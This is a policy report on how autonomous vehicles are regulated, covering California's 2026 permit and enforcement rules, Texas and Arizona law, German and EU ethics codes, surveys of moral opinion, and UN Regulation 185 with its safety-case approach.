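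The April rules also allow driverless freight trucks on California's roads, which the state had excluded. Trucks must keep to routes that are legal for their size, and they may use local roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less only on a direct route between depots and similar sites. The state still excludes hazardous cargo, bulk liquids, oversize loads and household moves. Buses with up to 15 seats may run if a public body or university operates them or is a partner.

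In June 2026, 36 companies held permits to test with a driver, down from a peak of 58, and six had received permits to test without one, according to the California State Assembly. Far fewer have reached commercial service.

### What the DMV examines

At every stage, the applicant must describe its safety case, the structured argument that its system does not pose an unreasonable risk. The description must cover 14 elements, including the operational design domain, testing, fleet maintenance, remote operations, cyber security and how the company investigates its own incidents. It must also address risks specific to machine learning. The DMV may bring in outside experts to help with the review.

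The California DMV requires companies to explain how their evidence supports their argument, but not to submit all of it. Its *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the changes made after public comment, describes the evidence as potentially very technical and voluminous. The department also declined to prescribe one engineering standard because no single standard covers automated driving as a whole. These choices keep the rules usable for companies with different designs, but they also make the review depend heavily on whether officials can tell a strong argument from a well-written one.

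Even so, California gets much more from companies than the federal government does. For nearly a decade NHTSA has invited companies to publish voluntary safety self-assessments, but it does not approve or comment on them, and companies have mostly submitted high-level descriptions, as Covington points out. Some commenters complained that California's safety case requirement goes beyond the industry's usual definition of the term, but the DMV rejected the complaint.

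Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the DMV must be satisfied that a system poses no "unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury" before it allows commercial service. The article does not define "unreasonable" or set a crash rate. British ministers also avoided a number, but they chose a human driver as the point of comparison, while California names none.

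Cities have less influence than in Britain. The company must tell local authorities in writing where and when its cars will run, but it does not need their consent. Robotaxi companies also need authorization from a separate state agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, and the April rules did not change those requirements.

### Dealing with emergencies and traffic offenses

Police can tell a human driver to stop or back out of a street, but California needed a 2024 statute, AB 1777, to give them that ability with driverless cars. Since 1 July 2026, companies applying for driverless permits for light vehicles have had to certify that staff will answer a dedicated emergency telephone line within 30 seconds, and will respond as quickly to officials using a voice link in the car. Staff must be able to immobilize the car, let an official move it, or move it as the official directs.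 During San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo, according to the California State Assembly.

Emergency officials can also close an area to automated vehicles by sending the company an electronic emergency geofencing message. The California DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), describes a zone that cars may not enter and must leave. The duty in the regulation is somewhat narrower. Within two minutes of receiving the message, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area, but the regulation sets no separate deadline for the cars to leave.

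Since 1 July 2026, an officer in California who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule has been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the company. The California State Assembly gives the start date as 1 January 2026, but the regulation allows officers to issue notices "Commencing July 1, 2026", and the California DMV's memo to companies, *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), gives the same July date.

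After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice where the car's registration papers are kept or gives it to a company representative at the scene. The company then has 72 hours to send it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer marks the driving as dangerous. A company that fails to pass on a notice risks its permit. The weakness of this arrangement is that, after a traffic stop, the DMV depends on the company to report its own alleged offense. The rules require officers to send the DMV a copy only when they issue the notice some other way, such as after watching a car without stopping it.

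A notice carries no fixed fine, and companies do not accumulate points as human drivers do. According to The Washington Times (2026), the DMV has said that it will investigate each notice and decide what the company must fix, and that it may restrict or withdraw the permit if the company cannot fix it. For a company with thousands of cars, one illegal turn matters mainly because it indicates how the same software will behave elsewhere, so correcting the software is more useful than a fine. But without set penalties, neither companies nor the public can tell in advance how many notices would lead the DMV to restrict or withdraw a permit.

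### Restricting a fleet without closing it

Until April 2026 the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. When robotaxis repeatedly blocked streets in 2023, it had to negotiate with Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, to halve its fleet voluntarily. That arrangement ended after a serious crash. The new rules let the department limit the number of cars or the areas, road types, weather or hours in which they operate, or require a person on board.

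The DMV must ordinarily give 30 days' written notice before it restricts a commercial permit. It can act at once if it finds an imminent hazard, which means a substantial likelihood of severe injury before officials could finish an investigation. The company may ask for a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime. To have it lifted, the company must show how it has dealt with the cause.

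The department used this power in November 2026. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that it barred Waymo from the state's freeways after the company's cars drove through construction zones. The order cited an imminent hazard, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026), and Waymo linked the order to recent encounters on Highway 101. The order covered only freeways, so the DMV could address the danger without ending Waymo's service on city streets. Under the old rules, the DMV would have had to choose between fully suspending Waymo and asking it to cooperate.

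Waymo then paused freeway driving across the United States, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). It had offered freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. A California regulator had therefore prompted a change in how the cars drove in Arizona and Florida, where it had no authority.

If NHTSA has an open recall on an automated driving system, the California DMV may immediately suspend the permit for the affected cars. A vehicle without manual controls can enter commercial service in California only if it meets all applicable federal standards or has an exemption, so a Cybercab service there would face the same dispute that NHTSA is now auditing.

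### Texas and Arizona

Texas has tried to attract the industry with light rules. A 2017 law allowed driverless cars that could obey traffic law, carried insurance and had a device to record their driving, and it barred cities from adding rules. Under a 2025 law, companies have needed state authorization to run commercial driverless services since 28 May 2026. To get it, a company declares that its vehicles can obey traffic law, comply with federal law and reach a minimal risk condition if the system fails, and it gives the state a plan for dealing with emergency services. If the cars endanger the public, the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles can restrict or withdraw the authorization.

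Texas now has a power to intervene after deployment similar to California's, but it does not require test mileage or review a safety case beforehand. The declaration about federal standards matters in Austin because Tesla's right to run the Cybercab there depends partly on the certification that NHTSA is auditing.

Arizona requires even less. Under a 2018 executive order that the legislature made law in 2021, a company must send the state a written statement that its driverless vehicles meet federal law, obey traffic law and can reach a minimal risk condition. It must also file a plan for how police should interact with the cars. The state does not examine the driving before service begins.

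The difference in approach probably influenced where companies started. Waymo opened its first public driverless service around Phoenix in 2020. This doesn't show that lighter rules produced worse driving, since Waymo runs much the same software in Arizona and California, and Arizona's dry, wide suburban roads are hard to compare with San Francisco's. But under lighter rules, officials learn less about a new company before its cars are on the road, which matters most when the company has no record elsewhere.

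### Whether Congress should override the states

Federal law already overrides state rules on anything a federal vehicle standard covers. Since no federal standard covers automated driving, California's permits have little to conflict with. The state's equipment rules are more open to challenge. Covington suggests that the required voice link and the light that shows when the automated driving system is on may encroach on matters NHTSA regulates.

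The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, which passed a House subcommittee by 12 votes to 11 in February, would raise the cap on exemptions from 2,500 vehicles a year to 90,000 and require manufacturers to prepare a safety case. It would also bar states from regulating the performance of an ADS, while leaving them traffic law and vehicle registration. The BUILD America 250 Act, a House bill to renew federal transport programs, contains provisions on automated trucks. Federal trucking rules, like the car standards, assume a driver, who must, for instance, set out warning triangles after a breakdown. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026, which leaves the state systems in force.

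Supporters of a federal override argue that a car should not have to satisfy 50 different regulators. The argument is strongest for trucks, which routinely cross state lines. A truck company that wants to operate without a driver in California must first complete a million test miles, at least 200,000 in the state, and then wait for a review that Texas does not require. If several large states adopted different mileage rules, a company might have to repeat much of its testing for each. NHTSA also has more vehicle engineers than any state motor vehicle department, so a single federal review could be better as well as cheaper.

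Opponents answer that there is no such federal review yet. An override passed before the performance rule exists would remove California's examination without replacing it with anything comparable, unless Congress also required NHTSA to review the safety cases. NHTSA would keep its recall power, but that power operates after a defect has appeared, and it does not let a state close one type of road to one company at short notice. The best recent example of the state power opponents fear losing is the state regulator's freeway order against Waymo, though Waymo might have stopped on its own or under pressure from NHTSA.

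The two sides are partly arguing about different rules. A company can't reasonably build a different voice link for every state, so equipment is a good candidate for one national standard. Withdrawing permission from a fleet that drives badly on local streets is much closer to licensing a driver, which states have always done. State test-mileage requirements fall between these two cases, and the case for overriding them would be much stronger if NHTSA finished its performance rule.

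The California Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers, vowed legal action after the state's rules opened its roads to driverless trucks, and leading state and federal policymakers have also promised to undo the rules, according to Covington. The union had sought a law requiring a trained person in every heavy automated vehicle. The legislature passed such bills in 2023 and 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both.

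## Ethical codes and surveys of moral opinion

Most approval rules concern whether a car is safe enough overall. They contain much less on how it should distribute the remaining risk among people, for example when keeping clear of one person means moving closer to another. Philosophers, lawyers and official committees have tried to settle this by argument, and psychologists have surveyed the public. So far, the arguments have influenced the law more than the surveys have.

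### Germany's twenty rules

Germany produced the first official code, after its transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017). The commission's 14 members, led by a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a Catholic bishop, the chairman of the consumer federation and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. They published 20 rules in June 2017.

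Some of the rules deal with privacy, hacking and the handover between car and driver. Rule 2 allows the state to license automated driving only if it is expected to cause less harm than human driving. Rules 7, 8 and 9 deal with crashes that the car can no longer avoid.

Rule 7 puts protecting human life first and requires a car to accept damage to property or animals if that prevents injury to a person. The members saw exceptions, since hitting a road tanker might cause an oil spill and hitting an installation might black out a city. They kept the rule because it would reduce harm in most cases and current technology could apply it, but could not yet apply a subtler one.

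Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another and forbids the people who create a traffic risk from sacrificing people who have no part in it.

Under Rule 8, true dilemmas, such as a choice between one life and another, have no standard answer. The commission's example is a car on a hillside road that detects children playing ahead. A human driver could steer over the cliff and die instead of hitting them, but if a programmer makes that choice in advance, someone else has decided on the driver's death. The commission also noted that under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court may find that the driver was not culpable. The commission did not think that such a judgment, made in hindsight about one situation, could become a general instruction written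 in advance.

The German ethics commission had most trouble deciding whether the number of people harmed should matter. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court had ruled, in a case about hijacked aircraft, that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others. The commission accepted this, but thought that programming cars to injure as few people as possible could be justified if it lowered the risk to every road user equally. It compared this to compulsory vaccination, which is in everyone's interest beforehand even though it will harm a few people whom nobody can yet identify. It still refused to conclude that a car may kill one person to save several. The members did not reach a consensus on cases where several people are already in danger and the only question is how many the car can save, and they recommended further study.

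These two positions are hard to combine. A program that reduces the total number of injuries will sometimes do so by steering toward the smaller group, and engineers write the program before anyone knows who the victims will be. Requiring everyone's risk to fall equally rules out some designs, such as a car that always protects its passengers at the expense of pedestrians. But it does not settle what a car should do when it must hit either one person on the left or three on the right.

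### What became binding in Germany

The transport ministry promised in August 2017 to implement and enforce the rules, according to Engadget's *Germany will implement ethical guidelines for self-driving tech* (2017). The government's bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), requires every driverless car to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce damage. If harm is unavoidable, the system must take account of the importance of what is at stake, with human life as the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it may not weight them by personal characteristics. Parliament kept these requirements in the 2021 act, and the explanatory memorandum attributes them to the commission, according to the Library of Congress' summary of the act, *Germany* (2021).

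| Commission's proposal | Position under the 2021 act |
|---|---|
| Human life before property and animals | Binding |
| No distinction by personal features | Binding |
| No offsetting of victims against one another | Not in the requirements for the car |
| No sacrifice of people who did not create the risk | Not in the requirements for the car |
| Less harm than human driving as a condition of approval | Not in the requirements for the car |
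| An independent public agency to learn from crashes | The authority that issues vehicle permits may collect operating data |

The binding statute is also slightly narrower than the original code. Rule 7 of the code puts any personal injury above property damage, while the statute gives the highest priority to human life and covers lesser injuries only through its general instruction to consider what is at stake.

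The lawyer Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, objects that the act regulates dilemmas only in part and is therefore a poor model for other countries. Kirchmair argues that the duty to protect life under the European Convention on Human Rights favors minimizing harm, possibly even when that means comparing numbers of lives. If the law does not decide these cases, carmakers will, and the public may never learn how. The commission held that a general rule would be wrong in too many individual cases. That is a good reason against a detailed rule, but it does not prevent companies from writing their own.

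### The European Union's expert group

*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020) sets out 20 recommendations from 14 independent experts whom the European Commission asked for advice. The group recommended that companies not offer services in ways that discriminate, that experts audit the algorithms, and that ordinary users be able to understand explanations of what a car did. It also called for a shared understanding of each party's obligations to the others and a duty to explain a car's behavior after something goes wrong. It wanted rules on blame that avoid both impunity and scapegoating, and fair compensation for victims, possibly without proof of fault.

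The first recommendation, on safety, is stricter than the German condition. Automated vehicles should not increase physical harm compared with a suitable benchmark for conventional driving, and no category of road user, such as cyclists or pedestrians, should be worse off. The requirement applies to every new model and every software update, so a good average across a fleet is not enough. Less congestion or pollution cannot make up for extra injuries.

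The group itself says its recommendation would be hard to enforce, because conclusive injury and death rates might take decades to collect. A company that updates its software every few weeks could never show from crash data that each version met the recommendation. It can be a goal for designers and a reason to monitor near misses, which are more common, but regulators could not use it as a test before approval.

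The recommendations were only advisory, and the EU adopted a few similar provisions. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 forbids weighting by personal characteristics when a risk to human life is unavoidable, in wording close to that of the German statute. It also forbids prioritising the protection of people inside the car over that of people outside, and requires manufacturers to take the vulnerability of road users into account. The last provision resembles the expert group's fifth recommendation, though the group's work may not have been the cause. The regulation has no separate test for each category of road user. Its only numerical criterion, an indicative death rate per hour of operation, covers everyone together.

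### The trolley problem and its critics

The commission's discussion of dilemmas draws on an older debate. In 1967 the philosopher Philippa Foot described the driver of a runaway tram who must choose between a track with five workers on it and a track with one. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson later replaced the driver with a bystander who can divert the tram, and compared this with pushing a heavy man off a bridge to stop it. Most people accept diverting the tram but not pushing the man, though in both cases one person dies to save five. Thomson called the difficulty of explaining this difference the trolley problem.

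German criminal lawyers had invented similar cases earlier. In 1915 Josef Kohler imagined a car that cannot stop in time and will kill someone whichever way the driver steers. In Hans Welzel's 1951 case, a railway official diverts a runaway freight car away from a crowded train and into three workers. Both lawyers asked whether a court should punish the person afterwards, whereas Foot and Thomson mostly took the right answer for granted and looked for a principle to explain it. Kirchmair therefore thinks the commission was wrong to treat Welzel's case as a legal version of the trolley problem. Kirchmair also points out that neither debate was about what a government should order machines to do in advance.

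Many philosophers also object that the trolley problem misdescribes driving. The tram cannot brake and has only two possible paths, and everyone knows who will die on each. A car can nearly always slow down and has many possible paths, and its software can only estimate what will happen on each. Bonnefon and colleagues note that it is also hard to say when a dilemma begins, because a car manages risk continuously until the crash. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, argue that research should turn to ordinary situations, such as approaching a crosswalk with a blocked view. Slowing down there protects any pedestrian who is hidden from view, but it delays everyone behind.

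The critics are right about the facts of driving, and a rule for pure dilemmas would rarely apply. Defenders of the debate can still reply that automated cars will have some unavoidable crashes and that engineers can influence who suffers in them. The moral choice therefore remains, but most of it lies in earlier settings for speed and distance, which affect people on every trip.

Under the EU group's sixth recommendation, a car's behavior in a dilemma is acceptable by default if the car followed the group's principles up to that point and no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the situation. A regulator can check this more easily than a theory of whom to save, because it can use records of the car's driving. But "reasonable" is hard to define, since a car could have avoided almost any crash by driving more slowly.

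The fifth recommendation covers how to distribute risk. Researchers would compare each type of road user's share of injuries with their share of time on the road. If cyclists suffered disproportionately, regulators could require cars to slow down near them or give them more room. The group would allow the same extra caution for children and wheelchair users, provided that cars can detect them reliably.

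This extra caution is compatible with the ban on weighting by age or physical condition if the ban applies only when a car must endanger one life or another, as in German law, and the caution applies in normal driving. But if nobody can say exactly when such a dilemma begins, it is also unclear when software must stop taking a child's age into account. A workable rule would let software use age and physical condition to predict movement, since small children do run into the road unexpectedly, but forbid any setting that values an injury to one person more than the same injury to another.

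### How far to pass a cyclist

*Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) examines an everyday choice about risk, whether to overtake a cyclist. In the simulation, the cyclist rides at 5 km/h on a road with two 3.5-meter lanes. No traffic is coming the other way, but the markings forbid overtaking. The researchers scored four options (passing with a small, medium or large gap, or staying behind) for three people: a policymaker who wants the car to stay in its lane, a driver who wants to save time, and a cyclist who wants space and dislikes having a car close behind for long.

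With equal weight for all three, passing with the smallest gap ranked first and staying behind ranked last. Other weights changed which option ranked first. The equal-weight ranking is a poor guide to what a car should do, because the scoring lets a driver's impatience offset part of a cyclist's safety, and the researchers chose how steeply each score falls. But the experiment shows that a planner with several aims contains a judgment about how much each person's interests count, whether or not anyone has written it down.

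An oncoming car makes the choice harder. Suppose the cyclist takes up the outer meter of the same road, the automated car is 2 meters wide, and the oncoming car is 1.8 meters wide and in the middle of its lane. If the cars meet beside the cyclist, the gap to the cyclist and the gap between the cars add up to 1.35 meters, so widening one gap narrows the other. The injury figures below are illustrative and do not come from a study.

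| Choice | Gap to cyclist | Gap to oncoming car | Cyclists seriously injured, per million encounters | People in oncoming cars seriously injured, per million encounters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close | 0.8 m | 0.55 m | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Pass wider | 1.0 m | 0.35 m | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Pass widest | 1.2 m | 0.15 m | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Wait, then pass | 1.5 m | No car alongside | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Of the three ways to pass immediately, a car that minimizes total injuries leaves 1 meter. A car that puts cyclists first leaves 1.2 meters and causes more injuries overall. The EU group would let cyclists gain only if the total harm to other road users did not rise. If human drivers now leave 0.8 meters, that condition rules out giving cyclists more room, because at 1 meter the injuries in oncoming cars double from one to two, even though the total falls. German law does not decide between these options,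 because everyone at risk is human and riding a bicycle is not a personal characteristic like age or sex.

Waiting is best by all three standards. If the oncoming car is 100 meters away and doing 30 km/h, it will pass within about ten seconds. Waiting is much worse in steady oncoming traffic, where the autonomous car might crawl behind the cyclist for minutes, the cyclist might feel pressured, and a driver behind might recklessly overtake both. The injury figures for waiting would then rise, and the autonomous car would again have to choose among imperfect options.

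Suryana and colleagues interviewed 18 specialists, 12 academics and six from industry, about whether an automated car may cross a solid line to pass a slow cyclist when the opposite lane is empty. The interviewees consistently put safety first but were flexible about crossing the line. The researchers found them through their own contacts and referrals, so their views do not represent the profession, let alone the public. Bonnefon and colleagues are stricter. They would let a car break a traffic rule for safety but not for comfort or efficiency, so a car that could safely stay behind the cyclist would have to do so even if its passenger was late for work. In Germany, the technical supervisor decides whether the car may cross the line.

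### Asking the public about dilemmas

Someone has to set the weights in such calculations, and some researchers have asked the public about the most extreme cases. *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), by Jean-François Bonnefon (who later chaired the EU group), Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, reported six online surveys of 1,928 Americans. In one survey, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its single passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Support was much lower when the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian.

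In another survey, people imagined riding with a family member and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to buy the car. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them to save more people. The median was also lower if the government required such sacrifices (21) than if it did not (59). *Ethical Challenges Concerning Liability of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bergmann, 2026) includes the same 76% figure, with the comment "but not for themselves".

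The researchers cautiously concluded that if automated cars are safer, a rule that puts buyers off could cause more deaths than it prevents. This argument assumes that people will do what they say in a survey about a product they have never used. It also assumes private buyers, while most driverless trips today are in robotaxis, whose passengers do not choose how the car is programmed to respond in a crash. The surveys are better evidence that people hold conflicting views than of how many would refuse to ride.

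Edmond Awad and colleagues built the Moral Machine, a website where visitors saw a driverless car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups should die. The groups varied in nine ways, including number, age, sex, fitness, social status and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Over two million people took part, and in *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018) the researchers analyzed about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The three strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries.

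Two of these preferences fit the German code reasonably well, since it puts people before animals and allows programming that reduces the number of injuries. But Rule 9 forbids any preference for the young. Awad and colleagues acknowledged the conflict and did not propose that majorities write the rules. They argued that people will buy automated cars, or accept them on the road, only if they can tolerate the rules.

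Critics have criticized both the method and its relevance. The participants chose to visit the website, and many were young, male and college-educated. The experiment also forced them to choose whom to spare. In 2020 the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported that most participants, when given the option of treating people equally, wanted cars to ignore features such as age and sex. This is a serious problem for the most controversial results, because the original design could not distinguish a person who favors the young from one who wants cars to show no preference.

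Kirchmair thinks the preference for saving more people survives this criticism, but warns that the scenarios were too simple to support a rule on numbers either. Foot and Thomson were puzzled because small changes in a story reverse people's judgment while the number of deaths stays the same. A survey that leaves out those changes cannot show how far the preference extends. Kirchmair still considers lay opinion relevant where studies measure it validly. The philosopher John Harris rejected the project more completely, arguing in *The Immoral Machine* (2020) that such an experiment cannot establish what is moral.

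### How much safer the public wants the cars to be

Surveys about acceptable safety are closer to the decisions regulators make. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk, some for human-driven cars and some for self-driving ones, and compared the acceptance rates. Respondents tolerated self-driving cars only if they were four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Half hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than today's.

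Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan offered an explanation in 2021, after three studies with 4,566 participants. People distrust algorithms, and most people think they drive better than average. A car that is somewhat safer than the average driver therefore seems to them more dangerous than their own driving. The researchers found these attitudes hard to change and warned that they could delay cars that would save lives.

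The UK Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) reports research in which participants learned about the subject and discussed trade-offs before giving a view. There were six workshops in three places, according to the government's consultation paper, *Automated vehicles*. Participants moderately supported the "careful and competent" standard, and supported it more once they understood that it sets a higher bar than average driving. They described such driving in terms of behavior, such as anticipating hazards and choosing a suitable speed, rather than crash statistics. One suggestion that others liked was to use the advanced driving exam as a benchmark.

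In the DG Cities survey, safety was not a priority for many respondents, although a stricter standard could raise support. Messages about the cars' own safety features worked better than messages about human error, but governments and companies often present human error as the main reason for automation.

The earlier consultation, which split 56% to 39% in favor of the "careful and competent" standard, is the weakest evidence of public opinion, because people choose whether to answer a government consultation and those who do often have a stake in the result. Several opponents wanted a more ambitious standard, while others feared that the cars would be unable to meet this one. The 39% therefore cannot be counted as support for a stricter rule.

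### What opinion can justify in a rule

Opinion research is good evidence about public acceptance, and a regulator may reasonably act on it where acceptance is the issue. The British workshops are a reason to explain that "careful and competent" means better than average, and to describe the standard as behavior that people recognize. Only driving and crash data can show whether cars that behave this way will crash less often.

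Public opinion can also help to choose between weights when the evidence leaves several defensible options. In the cyclist example, Parliament could legitimately accept somewhat more risk for people in cars to protect cyclists, and support from a well-informed majority of the public would be a good reason to do so. But respondents would first need to see estimates of the likely injuries to both groups. Small workshops let people discuss this evidence but cannot measure national opinion, so a government would also need a representative survey.

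No majority, however large, can justify sparing younger people over older ones. The ban on weighing personal features such as age protects people as equals, and it would offer little protection if it stopped applying whenever most people preferred to save someone else.

Surveys alone also cannot set the required level of safety. The survey of 499 people produced two answers, one about twenty times as demanding as the other, depending on whether people were asked what they would tolerate or what they hoped for. Waiting until either figure is met would delay cars that are already safer than human drivers, which is the objection British ministers raise against a stricter standard. A government might still wait if it expected an early crash to destroy public trust and delay the technology further, but it would need stronger evidence of this than a survey about hypothetical cars.

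## The UN regulation of 2026 and the safety case

After a government decides how safe an automated car must be, an authority still has to judge whether a particular car meets that standard. On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle rules, adopted two texts that require the manufacturer to make a written argument, called a safety case, that its car is safe enough. UN Regulation No. 185 and a parallel global technical regulation, No. 26, contain few pass-or-fail tests and rely mostly on the safety case, audits of the company and monitoring once the cars are on the road.

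### Two texts under two treaties

Both texts apply to automated driving systems at SAE Level 3 and above in cars, buses, vans and trucks. No. 185 also covers very small four-wheelers, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Under the new texts, the manufacturer defines the feature and the roads where it will operate, whereas the older UN Regulation No. 157 covers only automated lane keeping.

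If a feature relies on a person to take over, the system must check that the person is ready before handing over control. If nobody responds, the system must bring the car to a safe, controlled state, which the UN texts call a mitigated risk condition, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a guide from the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT. The handover rules may still change. This fall Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road-safety group proposed clearer wording, according to GlobalAutoRegs. They pointed out that one clause could be read as requiring the system to start handing over whenever someone in the car asks, even if that person is not ready to drive.

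Different groups of countries voted on the two texts. The European Union, Japan and Britain are parties to the 1958 Agreement, which adopts regulations by a qualified majority, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026). The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 Agreement, so they could vote on No. 26 but not on No. 185. No. 26 required consensus, so one objection would have blocked it. UN News lists all six as supporters.

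Regulation No. 185 will enter into force around 30 January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the parties object. The official treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) went out on 30 July 2026 and gave them six months to do so. UN News had reported that the rules would take effect roughly a month after the vote, which was wrong for No. 185. No authority can approve a car under the regulation until it is in force. No. 26 has no such waiting period. The parties established it in June, but it binds manufacturers only once a country puts it into domestic law.

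### What changes in each market

UN Regulation No. 185 will become binding in the European Union under international law, and the EU can use it either as a requirement or as an alternative to its own rules. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's analysis, manufacturers will probably need the new approval to sell Level 3 cars there.

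When one country that applies the regulation grants an approval, the others must accept it, so they rely on the skill of the authority that granted it. In January 2026 Switzerland asked whether the rules on an authority's competence also bind the authorities that must accept an approval. Britain replied that they bind only the authority that grants it. The Swiss authority may therefore have to accept a safety case that only a foreign authority has examined, for a car that will drive under Swiss traffic law.

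In comments on draft EU rules, the European Transport Safety Council said that an audit is not enough to show that a car obeys another country's traffic rules, and that authorities should check this in real driving there. This is a good point, because priority rules and road markings differ between countries and a company could easily overlook a local convention in its paperwork.

American law will probably change little. A country that finds it cannot adopt a global regulation has to tell WP.29 why, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the American law firm Sidley says the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations. Federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, so that a laboratory can repeat the test, but two honest reviewers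 could disagree about the same safety case. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance and has suggested topics including safety cases and safety management systems. The comment period runs until July 2027.

China published its own mandatory standard on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems and applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later.

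### The required level of safety

An ADS must be free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. Neither text defines this standard as a crash rate. The driving requirements are general, for example "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", and Sidley notes that they include no quantitative thresholds.

Britain proposed in May 2026 that manufacturers should have to explain how they apply the human standard. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) records that the proposal allows at least two methods. A manufacturer can compare its car with a reference driver (a model of a person with a fixed reaction time), or list the behaviors expected of a good driver and show that the car displays them.

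These methods can give opposite answers. Suppose a child runs out from between parked cars, 20 meters ahead of a robotaxi traveling at 50 km/h. According to *Automated vehicles*, some respondents to Britain's 2025 consultation said that courts treat 1.6 seconds as a reasonable time for a human to perceive a hazard and respond. The car covers 22 meters in that time, so a reference driver who takes 1.6 seconds to respond would hit the child before braking, and a robotaxi that did the same would meet the standard. Under the behavioral method, an assessor would ask why the robotaxi was traveling at 50 km/h past parked cars.

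In May 2026 a delegate from the group Sentient Futures proposed counting animals among the road users a car must look out for, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026). The draft already described animal behavior in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. But some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the delegates postponed the question.

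### What the manufacturer has to do

A safety management system concerns the company more than the car. If a remote assistant notices that cars keep stopping too close to tram tracks, in a working system the assistant knows where to report it and a named manager has to decide how serious it is. Engineers then change the software, and someone outside their team checks that the change worked and caused no new problem. An auditor can pick twenty old reports and trace how the company handled each one. The new rules require internal and external audits of this kind throughout the vehicle's life. These audits can show whether the company would notice bad driving, although they cannot show that the car drives well.

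The manufacturer must also show that its test methods are credible. If it relies on a simulator, for instance, it should be able to show that simulated cars take as long to stop on a wet road as real ones do. The authority can ask for demonstrations or further tests.

Each vehicle needs a data storage system that records safety-related events and resists tampering. The manufacturer must make the data retrievable in a standard format and explain how to read them. Otherwise, investigators might recover crash data that only the manufacturer could interpret.

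Finally, the manufacturer must monitor its cars in service. It must report critical and significant occurrences to the authorities, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The rules do not make these reports public.

Deaths are too rare to give early warning, so many British respondents wanted companies to report near misses too. Some industry respondents said such measures are neither useful nor practical for judging an ADS. Research that the European Commission presented in October 2026 counts against that view. The researchers used records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes to test how well simple measures separate crashes from normal driving. When a random crash is compared with a random stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead ranks the crash as riskier about 88% of the time. This is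 fairly good for such a simple measure, but it does not show that a fleet with fewer close approaches will later have fewer deaths.

### A safety case for one left turn

A safety case combines this evidence in one argument. It starts with a claim about the vehicle, divides it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each. Engineers usually begin from a list of hazards. *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), by the British engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA, lists collisions and harm to passengers from hard braking, moving doors, fire and assaults on board. The example below deals only with collisions, and its figures are invented.

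A robotaxi has to turn left across oncoming traffic at a junction without traffic lights, in a country that drives on the right. The speed limit is 50 km/h. The company claims that the car can make this turn without unreasonable risk. The turn takes 5 seconds, and the company adds a margin of 2 seconds, so it wants every oncoming vehicle to be at least 7 seconds away when the turn begins. To allow for some speeding, it assumes that oncoming traffic travels at up to 60 km/h. A vehicle at that speed covers 117 meters in 7 seconds, so the robotaxi must be able to detect oncoming vehicles from 120 meters away.

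| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The car detects every oncoming vehicle within 120 meters | 1,000 successes in 1,000 approaches on a test track, in sun, rain and darkness |
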